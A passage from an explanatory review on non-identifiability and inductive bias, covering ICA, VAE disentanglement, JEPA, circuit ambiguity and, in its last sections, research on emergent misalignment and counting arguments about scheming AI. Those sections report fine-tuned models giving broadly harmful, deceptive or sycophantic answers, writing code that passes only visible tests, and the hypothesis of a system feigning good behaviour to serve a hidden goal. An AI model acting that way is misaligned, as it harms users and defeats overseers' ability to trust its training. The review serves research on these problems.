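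Such inferences may succeed only within a limited range. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite set of uses settles which rule someone is following. It reports that small transformers trained on numerical tasks handle inputs slightly outside the training range but fail sharply on inputs further away. Success on mildly unusual inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the general rule.

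### Learning from examples in the prompt

Almost no prompt in natural language has a probability of exactly zero, but some are so rare that a model's answers to them hardly affect the loss. Reizinger and colleagues call a property ε-non-identifiable if some model without it has a KL divergence of at most ε from a model with it. They prove that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can be ε-non-identifiable for any ε above zero.

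They start from a source p for which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had already proved that in-context learning occurs. Each document follows a hidden topic, and a prompt consists of n examples on one topic, separated by a special token, and then a question. For instance, the examples might pair famous people with their nationalities. Given enough examples, p assigns the highest probability to the correct answer. The proof constructs a second model, q, as follows:

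1. Let q agree with p on every text except prompts of this form with exactly n examples.
2. On these prompts, move the probabilities of the two likeliest answers to their average, then make the second slightly larger. If p gives them 0.6 and 0.3, q might give them 0.449 and 0.451, so q now prefers the wrong answer.
3. The correct answer keeps at least about half of its probability. Each of these prompts therefore contributes at most about ln 2 times its own probability to the KL divergence.
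4. A text has this form only if the special token appears at n particular places. If the chance of this is at most c each time, with c below 1, the total probability of such texts is at most cⁿ.

The divergence is therefore at most about cⁿ·ln 2, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. With c = 0.5 and n = 20 examples, it is below 0.0000007.

The proof shows that a nearly perfect loss does not guarantee in-context learning. It does not show that training is likely to produce a model like q, which gives the right answer after fewer than n examples and the wrong one after exactly n. A learner with even a mild preference for simple functions should avoid such an exception.

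Real text also contains many lists and repeated patterns, so some in-context learning directly lowers the loss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) predicts several features of in-context learning from next-token training alone, but only for contexts like those in the training data.

### Equal functions that fine-tune differently

Even when models with different weights compute the same function (parameter non-identifiability), fine-tuning can make them behave differently. For example, the diagonal linear networks in the earlier table all output zero for every input before training, but training them on the same example led to different solutions.

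Reizinger and colleagues cite, as evidence from language models, the small transformers that Liu and colleagues treated as parameter settings of a larger one. The large model and the copy of the small one had nearly equal loss, but Liu and colleagues did not show that the two give equal outputs on every prompt, so the result is close to parameter non-identifiability but not a pure case of it.

### Real pre-training is far from saturation

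One objection is that these arguments assume a loss at or near its minimum, which Liu and colleagues reached only on simplified text. When the loss can still fall, it may still predict behaviour well, and models with equal loss may differ only slightly.

The best evidence for this view comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They found that the relation between pre-training loss and loss on downstream tasks depended mainly on the pre-training data. Model size, optimiser settings and even the choice between a transformer and Mamba generally had little effect. So we should expect two models with the same training data and the same pre-training loss to have similar losses on ordinary downstream tasks.

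This is compatible with the results on fine-tuning, because models that predict the same texts equally well can still differ in how much they forget later. They may also differ on rare prompts. If a model's loss is 0.01 per token above the minimum, it could give the correct token a thousandth of its true probability at about one position in 700, since ln 1,000 is about 6.9. Models with equal loss therefore have more room to differ when they are far from saturation.

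Theorists often assume a perfect loss to prove that models learn in context, but small transformers already do so when their loss is only close to the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and think inductive bias may explain it too. Further training on similar text should gradually correct mistakes on rare prompts, because each mistake adds a little to the loss. Completions of prompts that never appear in the text don't affect the loss, so changing them reliably requires different training data or a different inductive bias.

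## Can inductive bias recover a hidden explanation that the data leave open?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, inductive bias can lead training to one of them. Whether that explanation is true depends on how the data arose, which researchers cannot determine from those data alone. They can run a language model on a prompt that never occurs in its training text and read the answer, but they usually cannot look up the latent variables, the unobserved quantities that produced a data set. They face a similar problem when they try to determine which algorithm a trained network carries out.

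### Rotating Gaussian latent variables

Suppose two independent hidden traits, s1 and s2, produce people's scores on two tests. Each trait follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and both traits affect both scores:

x1 = s1 + s2 and x2 = s2 − s1.

Each score has variance 2. The covariance of the scores is the variance of s2 minus the variance of s1, which is zero. Because the scores are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. But separate traits t1 and t2, with x1 = √2·t1 and x2 = √2·t2, would produce the same distribution. Raising s1 by 1 would raise one score and lower the other, whereas t1 and t2 each affect only one score. We therefore cannot tell from test results alone, however many we collect, whether the traits are shared or separate.

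The separate traits are the shared ones rotated by 45°. Both sets fit the data equally well because the probability density of independent standard Gaussian variables depends only on the distance from the origin, which no rotation changes (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). The direction of cause and effect can be ambiguous in the same way. If two standardised Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.6, then "x2 is 0.6·x1 plus noise" and "x1 is 0.6·x2 plus noise" fit equally well.

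The tie disappears if the traits are not Gaussian. Let s1 and s2 each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The scores are still uncorrelated, but whenever x1 is 2, x2 must be 0. Because the scores depend on each other, they can't each reflect a separate, independent trait. Independent component analysis (ICA) can use such dependence to recover independent non-Gaussian latent variables from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale, if there are as many measurements as latent variables.

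### Non-linear mixtures

ICA loses this guarantee if the mixture can be any smooth, invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed this in 1999 with a construction that turns almost any pair of measurements into independent "causes".

Many different pairs of independent latent variables can explain people's heights and weights perfectly. In one pair, the first variable is height and the second is the percentile of a person's weight among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. We could equally start with weight and use height percentiles, or start with some combination of the two. We can then stretch each latent variable to give it any continuous distribution, so assuming non-Gaussian latents no longer helps. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018)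 calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem for neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A disentangled representation describes an image with numbers that each track one factor, such as an object's size or colour. They showed that for any two or more independent latents with a joint density, infinitely many other sets of latents have the same distribution and produce the same data, even though each new latent depends on all the old ones.

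For two latents spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can build such a set by converting each to a normal variable, rotating the pair by 45°, and converting back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). A decoder that first undoes these steps produces the same images from the new latents. A method given only the images can't determine which set is the original. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires both a model biased toward some latents over others and data that suit this bias.

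### Twelve thousand autoencoders

They then tested six methods designed to find disentangled representations, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latents, and its decoder turns latents back into an image. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for the difference between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. One version, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, a larger β tends to separate the factors better but makes the reconstructions worse.

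Locatello and colleagues trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image data sets, 12,600 networks in all. They used the same architecture and optimiser throughout. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each network separated those factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Networks with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than networks with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

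Someone without the true factors would not know which network to keep, because reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the good ones. Locatello and colleagues also chose the method and penalty strength on one data set and used them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the data set stayed the same. When the measure of disentanglement changed too, the figure fell to 54.9%. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

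### A tie broken by accident

Some of these networks did separate the factors well, which the theorem alone would not lead us to expect. Michal Rolinek, Dominik Zietlow and Georg Martius found a reason in their 2019 paper, *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. Engineers usually design the encoder to output a variance for each latent but no correlations between latents, so the covariance matrix of its distribution is diagonal. They do this to reduce computation, but it also makes the training objective favor some rotations of the latents over others.

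The encoder's distribution amounts to adding noise to each latent. Let s be the variance of the noise in one latent, and let m be the squared distance that the decoded image moves when this latent changes by one unit. If the noise is small, it adds about ½·m·s to the reconstruction error. The penalty contributes ½·β·(s − ln s − 1), which discourages making the noise too small. The best compromise is s = 1/(1 + m/β), and the latent then costs

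½·β·ln(1 + m/β).

Suppose that β is 1, and that position has m = 9 and brightness has m = 1. Suppose also that, if we treat the image as a point with one coordinate per pixel, position and brightness move it in perpendicular directions. Together they add ½·(ln 10 + ln 2), or about 1.50, to the loss. If we rotate the latents by 45°, each becomes a mixture of position and brightness with m = 5. The decoder can still produce the same images, but the amount added to the loss rises to ½·(ln 6 + ln 6), or about 1.79. An encoder that could correlate its noise would avoid this increase by rotating the noise too, but an encoder with a diagonal covariance can't. Training therefore favours latents that move the image in perpendicular directions. In a linear model these are the principal directions, along which the data vary most, second most and so on.

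*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) extended this result to other kinds of output and showed when a tie remains. If position and brightness both had m = 5, every rotation would have the same penalty, 1.79, so training the VAE would not favor any of them.

Kumar and Poole also mixed two Gaussian latents to make 4,000 data points and trained VAEs on them many times. With a diagonal covariance, the runs with the best objective values all arrived at the same latents, up to order and sign, but these need not be the true ones. Kumar and Poole drew the mixing directions at random, so the directions were generally not perpendicular. In the linear version of the experiment, the VAE favors perpendicular directions, so the best runs all arrive at latents that differ from the true ones by a fixed rotation.

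The random seed still mattered in the larger experiment by Locatello and colleagues. Kumar and Poole suggest that some runs may have stopped before reaching the best objective value, or that the limited data or the scoring methods may have caused the differences. They did not test these explanations.

### Removing the lucky alignment

In 2021, Zietlow, Rolinek and Martius tested whether VAEs had separated the true factors in benchmark images only because the images suited them. In those images, the factors happen to change the pixels in roughly the directions that VAEs favour. The researchers altered each image slightly to disturb this alignment while preserving all the factors. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, but a non-VAE method did as well as before.

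A small example shows why slight changes can be enough. Suppose that position and brightness both have m = 5, and we add to each image a pattern whose strength is proportional to position plus brightness. However faint the pattern, the VAE's loss is now lowest when one latent is the sum of position and brightness and the other is their difference. Anyone who knew the factors could still read both from the image.

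Preferences that researchers deliberately write into a model can fail too. In *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) studied networks that receive a hidden input z along with each observed input x. For example, x might be a patient's blood pressure and z their stress. In the simplest network, the output depends only on W·(x + z), where W is a weight. For any nonzero C, replacing W with W/C and z with (C − 1)·x + C·z leaves the output unchanged. A Bayesian learner chooses among these equivalent solutions using a prior that favours hidden inputs close to zero.

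Suppose that W is 1, the true hidden inputs have variance 1, and the observed inputs have an average square of 4. With C = 0.8, the weight becomes 1.25 and the hidden inputs become 0.8·z − 0.2·x. Their average square is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the prior on the hidden inputs favours the wrong weight. This effect grows with each example. With 1,000 examples, the wrong combination of weight and hidden inputs has about e^100 times the probability density of the true one. A prior on the weight counts only once, so it can't offset this.

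The problem can be addressed in this case because the wrong hidden inputs depend on x, which violates the model's assumption that hidden and observed inputs are independent. Yacoby and colleagues enforced this independence during training and got better predictions. Ordinary training does not enforce it, and the improvement relies on the assumption being true.

### Which latents do JEPA models recover?

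Related observations, such as neighbouring frames of a video, can narrow the choice further. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give related images similar or predictable representations, and it has no decoder. The encoder could do this by giving every image the same representation, so training needs something to prevent that. One version, LeJEPA, prevents this by pushing the representations toward a standard Gaussian distribution.

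*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that the best LeJEPA solution recovers independent Gaussian latents up to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that each latent z changes to ρ·z plus independent Gaussian noise between the two images in a pair, with ρ between 0 and 1, and that the latent's overall distribution stays the same. The images can depend on the latents in a complicated non-linear way.

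The proof splits each number in the representation into parts that are linear, quadratic, cubic and so on in the true latents. Between the two images, these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, which are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73 if ρ is 0.9. Making the two representations as similar as possible means maximising the correlation, and any non-linear part lowers it. The best solution is therefore linear, and the only linear maps that keep a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged are rotations and reflections.

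They also proved a converse, that among independent latents with a stable distribution and additive noise, every best solution is linear only when the latents are Gaussian. Gaussian latents make recovery possible here, up to a rotation, although they prevent it in linear ICA.

In simulations with up to 2,048 Gaussian latents, a linear readout of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the true latents. Klindt and colleagues then used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and the two images in each pair were similar enough, the true angles explained about 95% of the variation in the representation. When the angles came from recordings of the arm performing a task, they never explained more than 50%. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect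 of the non-Gaussian angles. Still, the same training method recovered the state of the same arm from one set of movements but not from the other.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from observations alone whether real latents are Gaussian. They point out that many important quantities are sums of many small ones, and that such sums tend to be Gaussian, but they describe this as an argument rather than evidence.

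### Choosing a rotation by counting links

A rotation can still mix a cup's position with that of the knife beside it. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by choosing the rotation with the fewest links between latents and the observed variables they affect. Suppose one latent affects only the first pixel and another affects both pixels, which makes three links. If we rotate the latents by 45°, each affects both pixels, which makes four. Zheng and colleagues proved that this method recovers every latent up to order and sign if no two latents affect exactly the same set of variables and the effects vary enough between images that they can't cancel one another.

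In experiments, the method separated the latents almost perfectly when these conditions held. When two latents affected exactly the same variables, it found the pair but could not separate them, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

When the conditions fail, a preference for fewer links can lead to the wrong explanation of the two test scores. The shared traits have four links to the scores, and the separate traits have only two. The preference therefore selects the separate traits even if shared traits produced the scores, and nobody could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

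### From the proofs to trained networks

In a 2025 position paper on learning without labels, Reizinger and colleagues argue that such theorems omit much of what determines the result in practice. Most assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible loss, and they do not account for the starting weights. Real training often stops just short of that loss, and models that close to it can still differ greatly, as in grokking.

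The assumptions about the data can also be unrealistic. For example, SimCLR is a method that gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image, and a well-known theorem about it assumes that the alterations are equally strong in every direction. That assumption does not describe the heavy cropping that SimCLR relies on. Networks trained with different methods nevertheless often learn similar representations. Reizinger and colleagues want a theory that explains when this happens, but so far they have proposed only a list of research questions.

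The effects that these theorems omit could help recovery as well as hurt it. In matrix completion, for example, small starting weights led gradient descent to the correct entries, but only because the true matrix had low rank.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether full access to a trained network's weights is enough to settle on a unique account of how it works. The test used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

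They first listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. For each circuit, they removed the rest of the network and tested whether the circuit still computed XOR, and 85 did. They then tried to read the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates. A reading is valid if each neuron's activations match the values of its gate and the gates together compute the right output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

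A simpler network shows how this can happen. Two neurons each output the number of 1s among the two inputs, and a third outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Adding half of each counting neuron and subtracting twice the third gives XOR. We can read a counting neuron as "at least one input is 1" by putting a threshold between 0 and 1, or as "both inputs are 1" by putting it between 1 and 2. The resulting gates can compute XOR as long as we read at least one counting neuron the first way, so the same weights already have three valid readings.

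Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from a different input, then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 matches in all.

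The ambiguity grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

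These counts overstate how many different algorithms are possible, because they include explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons. They also omit gates spread over several neurons, which would add explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also discuss the practical view that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

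### The clock and the pizza

Networks that give the same answers can also use different algorithms. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed this in 2023 with transformers that perform modular addition. Some transformers use the rule described earlier, which turns both numbers into angles and adds the angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Others use a different algorithm, which they call the pizza algorithm.

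On a dial with 12 hours, 5 and 9 are at 150° and 270°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between 5 and 9. This midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, at 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. For 0 + 2, the midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock, at 30°, and doubling gives 60°. All pairs with the answer 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock. The lines for the different answers divide the dial like cuts through a pizza.

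The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm, while one whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight learned the pizza algorithm. The clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplication because cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B. Ordinary attention can multiply, since its weights depend on the inputs. With equal weights, attention only averages its inputs, which gives the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses.

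Both networks got every answer right, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but the scores that they gave to the right answer could. If two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the dial, their halfway point is close to the centre, and its direction gives only a weak signal. The pizza network's scores therefore depended on the distance between the numbers, while those of the clock network mostly did not. (A network can compensate by using several dials on which the same two numbers lie at different distances.)

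The architecture is a useful but incomplete clue to which algorithm a network learned, because small changes to the settings or the starting weights could also change the algorithm, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

### What outside evidence can settle

A strong enough bias always produces a definite answer, but the answer is true only if the bias matches how the data arose. We can't confirm this match from the data, because all the competing explanations predict the same data. Agreement between training runs doesn't confirm it either, since the runs share the same bias. Kumar and Poole's best runs agreed even in cases where they would all be wrong in the same way.

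Data from a second environment can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose we give the two tests to another group, in which s1 has variance 4 instead of 1. If the traits are shared, the covariance of the scores changes from 0 to −3. Separate independent traits would still give a covariance of 0, so a covariance of −3 would rule them out, even though every trait is Gaussian. This assumes that in both groups the traits are independent and affect the scores in the same way.

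Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a similar result for non-linear mixtures. The data come from several known environments, such as different patients or periods of time. The distributions of the latents change between environments, but the mixture stays the same. The proof takes the logarithm of the data's probability density in each environment and subtracts one from another. This removes the effect of the unknown mixture stretching and squeezing the data, which is the same in every environment. The remaining differences determine each latent up to a separate transformation, provided that there are more environments than latents and the distributions change enough.

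An intervention can show more directly which explanation is right. If someone could raise s1 alone, both scores would change, which could not happen if each trait affected only one score. Setting x1 by hand and watching x2 would show whether x1 causes x2. But an intervention helps only if the explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues intervened on the XOR network, and both algorithms still passed. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out.

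Researchers can also test a bias on data whose true explanation they know. Locatello and colleagues scored their 12,600 networks this way, and Klindt and colleagues used the same approach to find that LeJEPA failed on the recorded robot movements. Passing such a test shows that a bias suits the benchmark. To rely on the bias elsewhere, researchers need a reason to think the new data arose in a similar way. The VAEs, for example, passed on the original benchmark images but failed after Zietlow and colleagues altered the images slightly.

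## When fine-tuning examples fit both a narrow and a broad lesson, which does a model learn?

Language models often learn the broad lesson, even though the examples don't require it. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on medical questions paired with harmful answers. The examples fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything", because they include no questions on other subjects.

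In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models with other data, such as bad medical or financial advice.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen data sets of this kind. For twelve of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour on other subjects, so the increase in the other models came from the content of the answers. The researchers also scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering users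 or agreeing with their mistakes). Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds had increased, so there is more than one broad lesson.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the highest-rated answers also caused some, though less. The highest-rated answers may have had this effect because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

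Surface features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

### Teaching only the narrow lesson

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a chat model to give bad advice only about medicine, starting with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They tried adding good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share was much smaller, the model learned neither to give bad medical advice nor to be broadly misaligned.

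They then added a penalty, so that training reduced

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects.

GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as similar questions and answers about subjects such as finance. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ on these rewritten examples.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
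|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore represent the narrow lesson, but ordinary training does not find it. If λ was too small, the penalty only hid the broad lesson. Such a model might give no misaligned answers to general questions, but misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. Models trained with a larger λ showed no misalignment under the same scaling, and the comparisons that follow use these models.

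### Efficiency, stability and a difference in loss

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning. In the first, they trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's activations. In the other two, they trained LoRA additions to the same layer's weights, one with rank 1 and the other with rank 32.

A solution is more efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small norm. To measure this, they multiplied each trained addition by a range of factors and recorded the training loss on the medical data at each norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm than the broad ones to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

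To measure stability, they replaced the trained numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets how much of it to mix in. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solutions in all three set-ups.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow lesson, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA additions moved to the broad solution, and the models became misaligned in general. (Adding the penalty to a model that had already learned the broad lesson eventually produced the narrow one.)

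The broad solution also had a lower training loss, so these results do not show inductive bias choosing between solutions that fit equally well. Gradient descent would move towards the broad solution because of its lower loss, even without any preference for small norms or stable solutions. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the narrow models had to satisfy the penalty as well as fit the medical data, and we would expect them to fit that data a little worse as a result. The experiment can't rule out another narrow solution that fits as well as the broad one.

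A model that behaves badly on every subject predicts bad medical advice better than one that does so only in medicine. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model first has to recognise medical questions, and that its loss rises sharply when it fails. Suppose the broad model gives every token in the training answers a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Suppose the narrow model gives 95% of the tokens a probability of 0.55, but misses the medical context for the other 5% and gives them 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.52, but so is its loss, at 0.80, because the logarithmic loss rises steeply as a token's probability approaches zero.

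Another participant doubted this because language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researcher presented the idea as a guess, and it remains untested.

### Searching for a better solution with the same loss

Zhang and colleagues looked for solutions that fit the narrow data equally well but behave better elsewhere. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly, and others raised and lowered it in cycles, which might move the weights to a different minimum.

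They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. With 24 test questions, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions it was about 2 points, so most of the apparent advantage had come from the small sample. Across the runs, lower training loss generally went with worse behaviour.

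No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. But the search covered only one model and one data set, and Zhang and colleagues accept that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models under many settings and measured how often each gave unsafe answers on the subject of its training and on other subjects. They converted each rate to a probit, its position on a normal distribution in standard deviations, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models lay close to one straight line. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line. These settings therefore reduced unsafe answers on other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of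 the training task.

The line is less reliable for models that weren't used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one model and used it to predict that model's results, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe answers.

Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If two models both give unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions, and further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 36% at a slope of 0.63 but only to about 26% at 0.37.

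Training can therefore produce models that have learned the medical lesson equally well but spread it less, if engineers restrict which weights may change. Mukherjee and colleagues matched the models by their rate of bad medical answers, not by training loss, so this comparison does not show that the models fit the training data equally well either. They do not know why training later layers spreads the behaviour less. The method failed for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

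### How pre-training makes one lesson cheaper

During pre-training, a model learns which kinds of behaviour go together. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use this to explain emergent misalignment. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens features with similar directions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Minegishi and colleagues found that this overlap pushes a model fine-tuned on narrow data towards harmful answers in general.

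On this account, the broad behaviour is a side effect of learning the narrow task. Soligo and colleagues instead describe it as the more efficient way to fit the data. A small linear model shows that both descriptions can be true. The input (1, 0) stands for a medical question and (0.6, 0.8) for a general one, so their dot product is 0.6. The model's output w·x measures how bad its answer is, and the only training example requires an output of 1 on the medical question.

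Gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, w = (1, 0). Its output on the general question is 0.6, so a large part of the bad behaviour spreads. The narrow solution, (1, −0.75), fits the example equally well and outputs exactly 0 on the general question, but its norm is 1.25 because the second weight has to cancel the overlap. If the overlap were 0.96 instead of 0.6, the narrow solution would need a norm of about 3.6.

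The narrow solution is also less stable. With ε = 0.2 in the noise formula, the broad solution's output on the medical question falls from 1 to 0.98. The narrow solution's output changes to 1.13 or 0.83, depending on the direction of the noise.

Unlike the models in the experiment, the small model would stay at (1, −0.75) if training started there, because the loss is already zero. The experiment's models left the narrow solution once the penalty was removed, which again suggests that their training loss could still fall.

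Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence that overlap matters. They recorded a model's activations on its training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, before and after fine-tuning. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets of activations changed. In one middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for random directions, but in the last layer it explained only 26%. These results are correlational and cover only the model's activations, not its answers.

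A more direct test is to change the pre-training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that contained different amounts of discussion about AI. More documents about badly behaved AI systems made the models behave worse, while more documents about well-behaved ones cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them. The result shows that pre-training affects a model's default behavior, but not yet that it affects how far a narrow lesson spreads.

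Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how far lessons spread. They trained 120 models, each on one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or writing code that passes only the visible tests, and under one of 15 fixed instructions. Some instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", left the model close to its default character, and others gave it an unusual role. The further the instruction took the model from its default character, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that instruction. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the habit spread was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

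To change the distance, they first trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful" instruction exactly as it would with no instruction. Without this step, the model used the test-passing trick 18.5 percentage points more often under the training instruction than under others, a difference that disappeared when the step was added. For sycophancy, the difference fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. However, it also fell to 16.9 after a similar step that hardly changed the distance, so extra training of any kind may explain part of the effect.

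An instruction can also make a model more likely to learn the narrow lesson. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then left it out during testing. The behaviour mostly did not carry over. The request already made the behaviour more likely, so training had less to change in the model's general character. Only requests whose meaning fitted the behaviour worked, and the models still very occasionally gave misaligned answers when tested without the request.

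### Can we predict the lesson by counting solutions?

Some researchers have tried to predict what training produces by asking which kind of solution is more numerous. *Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, discusses an argument of this type about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because doing so serves a hidden goal. According to this argument, many hidden goals would lead a system to behave well in training, but only a few honest motives would, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. In the general form given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

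Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,000,000 functions fit the examples. Virtually all of these functions get most other problems wrong. The network still generalised, although networks can also represent functions that fit their training data and fail on new cases.

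Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, we could give any event a probability of 50% by counting only "it happens" and "it doesn't".

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the count should cover weights or programs, not functions, because many different programs compute the same function. Suppose each program is a file of 1,000 bits. If a rule takes 100 bits, the other 900 can contain anything, so 2^900 files contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes 500 bits, only 2^500 files contain the table, even if varying the other 500 bits produces every possible behaviour on new cases. Far more files therefore contain the rule than the table, and the argument no longer predicts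 that networks will fail to generalise.

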